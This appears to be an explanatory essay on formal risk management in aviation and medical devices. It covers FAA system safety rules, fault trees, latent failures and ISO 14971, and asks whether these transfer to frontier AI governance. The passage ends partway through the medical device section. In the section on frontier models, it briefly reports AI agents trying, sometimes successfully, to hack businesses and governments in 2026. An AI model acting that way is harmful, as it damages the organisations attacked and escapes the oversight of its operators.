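# Risk management and safety standards in aerospace and medical devices, and whether the model transfers to AI

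## Formal risk management and the bodies that run it

In safety engineering, risk management means finding out how a product could hurt people, estimating how likely and how serious each injury would be, and changing the product until the remaining danger is small enough to accept. Most organisations do some of this informally, but in civil aviation and medicine the law requires it. The maker of an airliner or a pacemaker has to do the work in a set order, keep a written record of it and satisfy an outside body before the product reaches passengers or patients. Committees of engineers have described most of the methods in published standards, and regulators accept work that follows those standards as evidence that the maker has met the law.

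In 2026 some ministers, AI executives and safety specialists proposed a similar arrangement for the most capable AI models. Whether it could work depends on what the arrangement in aerospace and medical devices consists of, which few people outside those industries have had reason to learn.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In risk management, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is the injury itself. The boiling water and mains current in an electric kettle are hazards, and a scald or a shock is the harm. A hazard can sit on a kitchen worktop for ten years without hurting anyone. It causes harm only when a chain of events connects it to a person, such as when a toddler pulls the cord, the kettle tips and the lid comes off. Engineers can rarely remove the hazard, since a kettle has to boil water, but they can often break the chain, so they spend much of their time on it.

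Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose that out of a million kettles in use, 40 a year tip over onto a child, and one in four of those accidents causes a burn that needs hospital treatment. The risk of a serious burn is then 10 a year per million kettles. To decide whether the kettle is fit to sell, the maker also needs a criterion, which is the level of risk that counts as acceptable, say 2 a year per million. Estimating the risk is called risk analysis, and comparing the estimate with the criterion is called risk evaluation. People often treat these as one step, but they go wrong for different reasons. Better accident data can correct a bad estimate, but it cannot show that 2 a year is the right limit, so someone has to decide that and be accountable for it.

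The kettle causes 10 serious burns a year per million kettles, which exceeds the criterion of 2, so the maker adds controls, measures that make the harm less likely or less severe. A shorter cord halves the number of accidents, to 20. A locking lid keeps most of the water in, so only one accident in twenty now causes a serious burn. That leaves 1 serious burn a year per million kettles, which is under the criterion. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is called the residual risk, and a kettle of boiling water will always have some.

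A risk control can create a new hazard. A kettle's locking lid, for example, can trap steam and scald the hand that opens it, so the maker has to repeat the risk analysis. Backup controls can also fail without anyone noticing. Many kettles have one switch that turns the heater off when the water boils and a separate cut-out that acts if the kettle boils dry. If the cut-out breaks, the kettle still works normally as long as the boil switch does. Engineers call this a latent failure, meaning one that stays unnoticed until an inspection or a second failure reveals it.

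Suppose each switch is out of action in one kettle in a thousand. If the switches fail independently, both are out of action in one kettle in a million. But limescale might jam both, and if it does so in one kettle in ten thousand, the real figure is about a hundred times the calculated one. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several parts the designer assumed would fail independently. Much of aircraft safety analysis is a search for latent failures and common causes.

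### The general sequence

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), sets out the kettle maker's steps in a general form. It is a sixteen-page guideline from the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, and any organisation can apply it to any kind of risk. The process runs as follows, in the order of ISO's clause headings.

1. The organisation sets the scope, the context and the risk criteria. For the kettle that means which model, what sort of homes, and how many burns are acceptable.
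2. It identifies the risks, including those that have not yet hurt anyone.
3. It analyses each risk, estimating likelihood and severity with the existing controls taken into account.
4. It evaluates each risk by comparing the estimate with the criteria.
5. It treats the risks that fail the comparison, by redesign, by guards and warnings, or by dropping the product.
6. It monitors and reviews. The maker produced the estimates before the first sale, and the kettles are now in real kitchens.

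ISO defines risk assessment as the identification, analysis and evaluation of risks. Organizations consult the people affected and keep records throughout the whole process.

Makers set the criteria for acceptable risk before they assess the risk. A maker who already knew that the assessed risk was 10 would have an incentive to set the limit at 12 so that the product would pass.

ISO 31000 lists no hazards and sets no acceptable level of risk, so a firm could set its criterion at 50 burned children and still follow all six steps. It offers guidance, with no requirements that an auditor could enforce. Organisations can compare their practice with it, but ISO states that they cannot use it for certification. For this reason, aviation and medicine each have their own version of the six steps, with methods and acceptance criteria specific enough for an outsider to check. ISO confirmed the standard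 in 2023, and a committee is now revising ISO's draft of a third edition.

Risk management terms differ between fields, which causes unnecessary confusion. ISO's definition of "risk" includes opportunities as well as threats, while safety engineers use the word only for threats. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with over 100 contributing experts, divides risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. Its "mitigation" is ISO's "treatment", and covers what the kettle maker would call adding controls. The report also defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, so the child pulling the cord would count, whereas a device engineer would call the water the hazard. An AI developer and a device engineer who both report that they have listed the hazards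 may therefore have listed different kinds of things.

### Who does what

Aviation and medical device regulation divides up the work of managing risk, so the manufacturer doesn't choose the criterion for acceptable risk, estimate the risk and approve the result all by itself. The law sets the goal, a standard gives a method, the manufacturer produces the evidence, and someone else checks it.

| Actor | Aircraft | Medical devices | Part of the work |
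|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Airbus, Boeing and their suppliers | Makers of pacemakers, scanners, insulin pumps and so on | Identifies hazards, estimates and controls risks, produces the evidence |
| Regulator or approving body | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US; European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US; notified bodies in the EU | Examines the evidence and grants or refuses approval; the regulators also issue detailed rules and guidance |
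| Standards-developing organisation | SAE International and RTCA in the US; EUROCAE in Europe | Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) in the US; ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) worldwide | Writes the methods down |
| Accident investigator | A state body separate from the regulator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board | Usually no separate body; the manufacturer investigates and reports to the authorities | Finds out what happened, so that it does not happen again |

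Legislators and regulators keep the legal goal general. For a large airliner, the central requirement sets how improbable a catastrophic failure must be, and the manufacturer has some freedom in how to show that the aircraft meets it. One reason to leave test methods out of the law is that rules can change too slowly to keep them up to date. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023), a workshop report on what AI could learn from standards in other fields, describes the US workplace-safety regulator's seven-stage process for making a rule, which officials and industry speakers at the workshop said can take 10 to 12 years.

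A standards-developing organisation writes technical standards through committees that follow published procedures. It usually produces consensus standards, which a committee adopts by general agreement among the affected interests after considering comments and objections. Many committee members work for manufacturers. The procedures matter because these members know the equipment best but also have the most to lose from a demanding standard. Following a standard is usually voluntary. A manufacturer may use another method if it can persuade the regulator that the method works, but few try because arguing a case from scratch is expensive.

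This checking is called conformity assessment. Narayanan and colleagues give the ISO and IEC definition, a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and the methods include testing, inspection, auditing and certification. Assessors vary in how independent they are of the manufacturer. The FAA, EASA and the FDA are public authorities. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU member state has designated to assess devices, and the device maker chooses it and pays its fees. For the simplest devices, such as a walking stick, an EU manufacturer declares conformity without any outside body.

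Accident investigators are outside this chain. Their rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency whose standards national aviation regulators apply. Hassan Shahidi, who runs the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, explained in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that investigations exist to establish what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots and mechanics have less reason to withhold information when the investigator's report does not assign blame, and regulators and standards committees can act on what the investigator learns.

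### Frontier models and the appeal of aviation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so models drop out of the category as better ones arrive. General-purpose means that the same model can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of data instead of programming each behaviour, and cannot fully predict what it will be able to do. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Policy interest rose sharply in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The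 Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days later Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's, The Straits Times reported.

Policymakers looking for a precedent for AI had more often turned to nuclear weapons. Regroup Playbook's newsletter essay *Look to the Skies* argues for aviation instead, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. Its main example is a failure in the autumn of 2026, when bad data from a telecoms fault disrupted American radar and radio links and the FAA halted departures across the country. Controllers followed procedures they had ready, and more than 3,500 aircraft that were already in the air landed safely over four hours. This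 is a fair example of a good control working during a failure, though the aviation industry agrees on what counts as a failure. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but there is little agreement about how far safety should take priority in AI.

### Testing the comparison one step at a time

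Aviation's approach to risk management is too large to transfer to AI, or fail to transfer, all at once. It is more useful to ask, for each step, what aircraft and device makers have that makes it work and whether AI developers have it too.

Identification works for a pacemaker partly because the maker knows what the device is for and has a long record of how earlier ones failed. Analysis works when components have measured failure rates and bench tests predict behaviour in use. Evaluation needs a criterion that someone other than the seller helped set. Monitoring needs people who report incidents and investigators with access to the records.

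The division of labour needs a law that sets its goal. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers, is a popular model for AI proposals. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that it functions only because it enforces statutes that Congress passed and a government agency supervises it. An AI standards body without such a statute would have a committee and a method but no legal goal for them to serve.

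Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, of the kind that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. They also found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable. Their criticism that incident reporting is thin is the most likely to become outdated, because California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note.

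A "no" on the test can mean that nobody has built the thing yet. Aviation had some of its first international rules in 1919 but its global body only in 1947, and it learnt much of what it knows from crashes. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, told The Straits Times that AI can make the same progress far faster because the goal is already known. He may well be right about an incident-reporting scheme or an accident investigator. It is less clear that he is right about the failure rate of a product that changes every few months and that people use for purposes nobody listed in advance. The obstacle there may be the technology itself, in which case a new institution would face it too.

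## Assessing the safety of an aircraft system

Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309) governs the safety of an airliner's systems in the United States. It applies to nearly all the equipment on board, from flight controls and hydraulics to cockpit displays, and requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. The regulation describes how rare in words such as "remote" and "extremely improbable", and the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the numbers. EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, uses the same severity classes and probabilities.

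The circular refers manufacturers to two SAE International standards for working methods: ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. Engineers assess the aircraft's functions first, then the proposed design, then the finished design, and look for common-cause failures throughout.

Suppose a manufacturer is designing the system that moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The system has two channels, each with its own computer, power supply and actuator (the ram that pushes the elevator). Channel A normally moves the elevator while channel B stands by to take over. Real airliners have more backup, but two channels are enough to show the method.

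### Functional hazard assessment

Engineers begin with what the system is for, before its design is settled. In a functional hazard assessment, they work out how each function could fail and what would follow. For example, an elevator's function is to control pitch. The aircraft could lose that control completely, or keep it with no backup left. The elevator could also move without a command, which may be worse than not moving at all. Each of these is a failure condition, meaning an effect on the aircraft or on people caused by one or more failures or errors.

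The engineers then classify each failure condition by severity, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and how the crew could respond. If the elevator suddenly pitches the aircraft nose-down at cruising altitude, the pilots may have time to recover, but they may not if it happens just before touchdown.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Term in the regulation or circular |
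|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead seat-back screen | No limit | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | Probable |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | Remote |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | Extremely remote |
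| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | Extremely improbable |

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, averaged over the whole fleet's flying. Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor conditions, because ordinary industry practice already meets that limit. The line between hazardous and catastrophic is a choice, and regulators have disagreed about where to draw it. When the FAA revised the regulation in 2024, Canada's aviation authority argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, explaining in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which published the new rule, that the change would have broken with long-standing practice and with EASA's definition.

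Losing both elevator channels is catastrophic, so its limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Losing one channel, with a warning to the crew, might be major. These classifications also determine how much analysis the manufacturer has to do later, so the FAA wants to see them early and discuss them with the manufacturer. It also wants engineers to consider functions together, since failures that are minor or major separately can be hazardous or catastrophic when one fault causes them all. This step relies on service experience and judgement. If the engineers overlook a failure condition here, it has no limit to meet, and even flawless calculations for the other conditions won't reveal the omission.

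### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure while certifying Concorde in the 1960s and writing the requirements that followed. The FAA gives their reasoning:

1. Severe accidents occurred about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them were due to the aircraft's systems, so a new aircraft should have fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour from that source.
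3. Adding up every catastrophic possibility on an aircraft to check it against that total was impractical. The regulators assumed that there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Only the accident rate in this calculation is close to an observed figure. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the regulators assumed the 100 because they needed a number to divide by. If a modern aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, they would add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the entire accident rate the British started from.

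The FAA keeps the figures because aircraft designed to them have proved acceptably safe in service, and it warns against reading them as accident-rate targets. Half a century of service supports the figures better than their derivation does, although it is evidence for them only in combination with the cautious design and engineering judgement used alongside them. Anyone proposing a numerical limit for AI would have no comparable accident record to start from.

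Manufacturers cannot verify a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by testing. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers therefore have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure.

### Preliminary system safety assessment

Engineers do the preliminary system safety assessment while the proposed design is still cheap to change, to check whether it could meet its limits. Their main tool is often a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to its causes.

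The example's tree has "loss of pitch control" at the top, which happens only if channels A and B both stop working. Each channel stops if its computer, power supply or actuator fails. Suppose records of similar equipment show 4 computer failures, 3 power supply failures and 3 actuator failures per million hours. Engineers add the rates when any one of several failures is enough, so each channel fails 10 times per million hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. They multiply the probabilities when several failures have to coincide.

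Suppose that flights last five hours and that an automatic test confirms before every take-off that both channels work. The calculation is then:

- Chance that a given channel fails during the flight: 10⁻⁵ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵
- Chance that both fail during the flight: 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹
- Average per flight hour: 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 5 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is half the limit, so the design passes.

The tree also shows which combinations of failures would cause the loss of pitch control. Engineers call the smallest such combinations minimal cut sets. This tree has nine, each pairing one part of channel A with one part of channel B. Suppose a designer saves weight by running both channels from one power supply. The supply then appears on both sides of the tree, and its failure alone causes the loss. If it fails 3 times per million hours, the design exceeds the limit by a factor of 3,000. Even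 a supply that failed once in ten billion hours would be unacceptable, because a single failure would still cause the loss.

### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

The regulation requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from any single failure, however unlikely. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive, which is called fail-safe design.

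One reason is the quality of the evidence. In a fleet flying 3 million hours a year, a channel with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour fails about 30 times a year, so engineers can count the failures and correct the estimate. They can't check the estimate this way for a part that supposedly fails once in ten billion hours, because they would expect to see no failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), since replaced by the current circular, stated that even extensive service experience without a failure "can never be enough" to show that a failure will not happen. If the estimate for that part turns out to be a thousand times too optimistic, the aircraft also has no backup when the part fails.

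The FAA allows exceptions to this requirement. A manufacturer can leave out a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but the manufacturer cannot use probabilities to argue that point. Some failures have their own regulations, including the break-up of a spinning engine disc that throws fragments through its casing. The FAA says it inadvertently removed the requirement from the general regulation in 1970, and that manufacturers kept following it until the agency restored it in 2024.

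### System safety assessment

Once the design exists, engineers assess it again using the actual equipment, its test results and its failure data. This is the system safety assessment. A common method is failure modes and effects analysis, which runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The engineers start with a part, list the ways it can fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the aircraft. For the two elevator actuators, the entries might look like this:

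| | Channel A actuator | Channel B actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Loses pressure | Loses pressure |
| Failures per million hours | 3 | 3 |
| Effect on the channel | Stops moving the elevator | Cannot move the elevator if needed |
| Effect on the aircraft | Channel B takes over, leaving no backup | None yet |
| How anyone finds out | Immediate cockpit warning | At the next test |

The actuators are identical, but a failure in channel B is latent because the channel is idle in normal flight. This hardly matters if the system tests channel B before every take-off.

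Suppose airlines complain that the test delays departures, and the manufacturer moves it to a workshop visit every 1,000 flight hours. The chance that channel B has failed then rises from almost zero just after a visit to 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or 1 in 100, just before the next one. The average over the interval is 1 in 200. Channel A still fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the aircraft loses both channels at an average rate of 10⁻⁵ ÷ 200, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 50 times the limit. The FAA accepts figures up to about three times the limit because the data are imprecise, but this design is still far outside that margin.

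Failure modes and effects analysis also has weaknesses. According to the FAA, it is not feasible to list every failure of every component in modern microelectronics, so engineers analyse functions instead and may make up for the lost detail by assuming that every failure has the bad effect. They also tend to record only the dominant ways a part fails, which can leave out obscure failures such as an intermittent short circuit in the wiring to a monitor, which might stop the monitor from detecting the fault it is there to catch. A fault tree can help by showing where an obscure failure would do the most damage.

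Manufacturers don't do all this for every system. For a major failure condition, a good service record on a similar aircraft may be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually need a detailed analysis that records the sources of the failure rates, the assumptions, and any action the crew or mechanics must take. The manufacturer then considers the separate assessments together to confirm that the whole aircraft complies.

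### Latent failures and the 2024 rule

The average of 5 × 10⁻⁸ reveals the problem with channel B, but an average can also hide a latent failure. If a backup is out of action on one flight in ten, and the part it protects fails once in a hundred million hours, the average rate of losing both is 10⁻⁹ per hour. That meets the limit, yet on those flights a single further failure would be catastrophic. The FAA acknowledged that, before the 2024 rule, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could cause a catastrophe.

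One of its examples is the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004. The FAA attributes the crash to a latent failure combined with one other failure in the thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. The FAA later ordered a third lock for the system, so that three failures would have to coincide.

The new rule took effect in September 2024. It requires manufacturers to eliminate, as far as practical, every significant latent failure, meaning one that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. If they cannot eliminate one, they must minimise the time it stays hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet its limits even with the latent failure already present, which the elevator would not.

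The rule is stricter where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. This applies to Channel B, which is tested every 1,000 hours, so the manufacturer would have to show the following.

1. It is impractical to add more protection against the failures. This would be hard to argue, because the original design had a test before every flight.
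2. With the latent failure already present, the remaining chance of a catastrophe is remote, about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. If channel B is dead, only channel A has to fail, and it does so at 10⁻⁵ per hour. The design passes with nothing to spare.
3. The probability of the latent failure is no more than 1 in 1,000. The FAA calculates this in its worked example from the full time between checks, not the average, so the figure for channel B is 1 in 100. The design fails by a factor of ten.

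Testing channel B every 100 hours would satisfy the 1-in-1,000 limit, but the average rate of losing both channels would still be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit for that rate. The manufacturer has to meet both limits. The FAA calculates that, in a case like this one, if the remaining part fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability of the latent failure can be at most 10⁻⁴. For channel B that means a test every ten hours, or every second flight. The manufacturer might as well have the system test itself whenever it powers up. The FAA prefers this sort of solution to a workshop check at long intervals.

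The FAA had proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for all significant latent failures unless the manufacturer could show that meeting it was impractical. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where three or four other failures had to occur before anyone was in danger. The FAA kept the limit in the rule for two-failure combinations and moved the general version into its circular, as one acceptable way to comply.

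The rule also makes some maintenance mandatory, because a calculation that assumes a check every ten hours is valid only for aircraft that are checked that often. If the safety assessment relies on a particular check to prevent a dangerous failure, the manufacturer may have to list it among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which operators must follow. The FAA illustrates the need with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A mechanism that adjusts the tail had worn out because mechanics had not lubricated it enough.

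The FAA estimated that the change would cost manufacturers little or nothing extra, because they already had to meet very similar requirements that EASA had adopted in January 2020.

### Common-cause analyses

As with the kettle's two switches, multiplying the separate failure probabilities is correct only if the channels fail independently. Engineers check for independence alongside the other assessments, using three kinds of common-cause analysis.

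In zonal safety analysis, engineers examine the aircraft one area at a time. The two channels may be separate on a wiring diagram while their cables run side by side under a pipe that could leak on both. For particular risk analysis, engineers take an event from outside the system, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, a fire or a lightning strike, and trace everything it could damage. In common mode analysis, they look for shared causes of failure, such as a faulty batch that both actuators could have come from or a mistake that the same mechanic could make on each.

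Identical software is another shared source of failure, since one error could stop both computers at once. The FAA explained in 1988 that engineers cannot give that error a probability because it is not feasible to tell how many errors, or what kinds, remain after development and testing. Manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, which the section on software covers.

If 1% of failures in the design that tests both channels before every flight disable both channels together, the rate of shared failures is 1% of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is 100 times the limit and 200 times the figure from the fault tree. Better parts would not solve the problem, because making each channel ten times as reliable would make independent double failures a hundred times rarer but shared failures only ten times rarer. A third channel would not help either if the same cause could disable it too.

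The design also breaks the single-failure rule. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Reducing the shared portion from 1% to 0.01% would therefore lower the probability to about 10⁻⁹, but the aircraft still wouldn't comply. The manufacturer has to address the cause, for example by rerouting a cable or using a different design for one channel. No two parts of the same aircraft are perfectly independent, so someone has to judge when they are independent enough. I would put more weight on that judgement than on the exact probability.

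### What the numbers depend on

The failure rates come from parts already in service, ideally the same parts in the same conditions. They describe the middle of a part's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. The FAA accepts that such data are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates. If both elevator channels fail three times as often as estimated, the chance of losing both is nine times higher, and the design that passed at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ fails at 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. For new technology without a service record, the FAA wants extra caution in the design or the analysis. Once manufacturers have service data, they can relax that caution, for instance by extending the time between checks.

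Independence matters even more. It accounts for the entire 20,000-fold difference between the failure rate of one channel, 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that of a pair, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Flight tests could never confirm that difference, because producing a handful of double failures would take billions of flight hours.

The calculations also assume that the aircraft stays within a known range of conditions. Its approved flight manual sets out its normal operating limits, and engineers consider the weather and other surroundings they can reasonably expect it to meet. The FAA publishes probabilities for many of these conditions, such as 4 cargo fires per 100 million flights. It lists two figures for flight conditions that call for a stall warning, an older one of 1 flight in 100 and a newer one of 4 in a million. It has no accepted figure for ice worse than the aircraft's certification covers, so a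 manufacturer must justify its own or assume that the ice is there. The definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts.

Finally, the calculated probabilities depend on a trained crew responding correctly. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a pilot or mechanic will make an error. Instead, pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists judge, sometimes using a simulator, whether the crew would recognise a warning and could act on it in time without exceptional skill. If so, the analysis can treat the action as done. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document the pilot response times they assume. Assumptions about the crew can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. If pilots had to switch the elevator to channel B by hand, and missed the warning once in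 a hundred times, the missed warnings alone would cause a loss of pitch control at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit.

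## Managing the risks of a medical device

A medical device can hurt a patient while working as its maker intended. A scalpel has to be sharp, and a defibrillator has to deliver an electric shock. Device makers therefore look for harm from normal use as well as from failures, and they may have to weigh a danger they cannot remove against the device's benefits.

The main method for managing medical device risk is ISO 14971, now in its 2019 edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*. It applies to every kind of device, including software, from first design to disposal. Hovestadt, in *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to European directives that legally required risk analysis for devices and to a 1997 European standard that supplied a method. ISO also publishes a longer guide, ISO/TR 24971, on how to carry out each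 step. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the guide unchanged as *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023).

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a hospital infusion pump. The pump pushes a drug from a hanging bag, through a tube, into a patient's vein at a set rate. Hospitals will use it for ten million infusions a year. The figures are illustrative, but real manufacturers follow these steps.

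### The plan and the file

Top management first writes a policy on how to set criteria for acceptable risk. For each device, staff then write a risk management plan that names who will do the work and who can approve it, and sets the criteria before anyone assesses a risk. The pump manufacturer decides that no hazardous situation may cause more than one death or permanent injury per ten million infusions, which is one a year.

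Every later step adds records to a risk management file. The file can be an index to documents kept elsewhere, but a reader must be able to follow each hazard from its discovery to its residual risk. That reader might be a colleague authorized to approve the work, an auditor, a notified body or the FDA. The questions in the right-hand column follow from ISO's requirements and advice.

| Step | What it leaves behind | What a reviewer looks for |
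|---|---|---|
| Planning | Risk management plan | Do the criteria predate the results? Do they cover risks whose probability nobody can estimate? |
| Intended use and misuse | Description of patients, users, surroundings and predictable misuse | Did anyone watch real users, or only ask the designers? |
| Hazard identification | List of hazards, hazardous situations and the events that lead to them | Does it include normal operation as well as faults? |
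| Estimation | Probability and severity of each harm, with definitions of the levels | Where did the probabilities come from? |
| Evaluation | A decision on each risk | Did the manufacturer apply the criteria in the plan? |
| Control | Chosen measures, with proof that they are in place and that they work | Why did the manufacturer reject safer options? What new risks did the measures bring? |
| Overall residual risk | A judgement on the whole device, with reasons | Did people with clinical experience take part? |
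| Review | Risk management report | Did the manufacturer finish it before the first sale? |
| Production and use | Records of complaints, other information and the response | Have the estimates changed to match experience? |

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The manufacturer describes what the device is for, which patients it will treat, who will operate it and where. The pump is for adults on hospital wards, and trained nurses will operate it. If hospitals start sending patients home with it, most of the later estimates will be wrong, because they assume that a nurse is nearby.

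ISO also requires the manufacturer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. This includes slips, deliberate shortcuts and using the device for another medical purpose. For example, the manufacturer should expect that a nurse may silence a pump's alarm because it keeps going off.

A warning is not always enough to prevent misuse. In one of the guide's examples, a manufacturer tests the warnings on a single-use device and finds that users understand them but that some would reuse the device anyway. The manufacturer then has to assess the risk of reuse and may need a physical control, such as a syringe that destroys itself after one injection. Manufacturers get better at predicting misuse as they watch people use the device, so they repeat this step throughout the device's life.

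### Hazards and hazardous situations

ISO puts a stage between the hazard and the harm called the hazardous situation, a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. For the pump, one hazard is the drug, a strong opioid that relieves pain at the right dose and can stop the patient breathing at a higher one. The hazardous situation is free flow, which happens when a nurse takes the tube out of the pump without first closing the tube, and gravity empties the bag into the patient. The harm is brain damage or death.

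ISO's guide has 37 sets of questions to help manufacturers find hazards. Some are obvious questions to ask about a pump, such as whether it delivers substances to the patient. Others cover distractions where people use the device, or whether users would notice an error made by a device with some autonomy. ISO warns against using the questions as a checklist, since no list covers every device.

Manufacturers can also use fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis, as aircraft engineers do. In *Probability of Occurrence*, a discussion among device specialists, Bills (2023) points out that failure modes and effects analysis finds only hazards that arise from single faults, whereas free flow can occur with no fault in the pump. The method also requires a fairly complete design, and by then changes are expensive. Bills recommends starting with a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler list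 drawn up while few details exist, and using failure modes and effects analysis later to catch anything the list missed.

### Estimating the risk with P1 and P2

ISO's guide splits the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose free flow happens in one infusion in 100,000, so P1 is 10⁻⁵. Often the bag is nearly empty or a nurse notices in time, so suppose only one free flow in ten kills or permanently injures the patient, which makes P2 0.1.

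- Probability of harm per infusion: 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶
- Harms a year: 10⁻⁶ × 10,000,000 = 10

The criterion allows one, so the design fails.

P1 may be the product of several probabilities. The guide gives the example of a mains-powered device in which insulation cracks (1 in 100), the cracked piece falls off the wire (1 in 10), the user switches the device on (1 in 10) and then removes the cover (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives a P1 of 10⁻⁵ for exposure to a live wire. P2 depends on the harm, and is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. The manufacturer should consider all three, since the worst harm is not always the largest risk.

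As with the elevator's two channels, the events may not be independent. A damaged wire could make the device stop working, which might lead a user to take the cover off and look inside. P1 would then be higher than calculated.

Some practitioners think the split is counterproductive. In the same discussion, Dan O'Leary, who teaches the subject, calls it "pedagogical and not practical", because each part is hard to estimate and a single figure for either hides a wide range. He would estimate the overall probability directly, as a range spanning a factor of ten. For free flow, that range might be 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, or 10 to 100 harms a year. Both ends exceed the criterion, so the manufacturer reaches the same decision with less effort. Bills agrees that ISO never required the split, and explains that it began as a way to teach people that the probability of a failure is not the probability of harm.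 The split is still useful for choosing controls, because some prevent the hazardous situation and others limit its consequences.

ISO advises manufacturers to use numbers when they have good data. When they don't, it prefers a description that qualified experts agree on, such as "unlikely during the device's lifetime", to a precise-looking figure that nobody can support. If a manufacturer knows only one of P1 and P2, it can set the other to 1 and see whether the result is clearly negligible or clearly too high.

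For some risks, even a description of the likelihood is guesswork. The guide's examples include software failure, poorly understood new hazards, and sabotage. In these cases the manufacturer judges the risk by severity alone and concentrates on preventing the hazardous situation or the harm. This scope is wider than aviation's, which excludes sabotage.

### Choosing controls

The manufacturer considers three kinds of control, in order of how well they generally work:

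1. **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard or makes the harm less likely or less severe. The pump could use a syringe too small to hold a dangerous dose.
2. **Protective measures** stop the hazardous situation from arising, or stop it from leading to harm. A clamp on the tube could spring shut whenever the tube leaves the pump.
3. **Information for safety** tells people what to do. A label could remind nurses to close the tube by hand.

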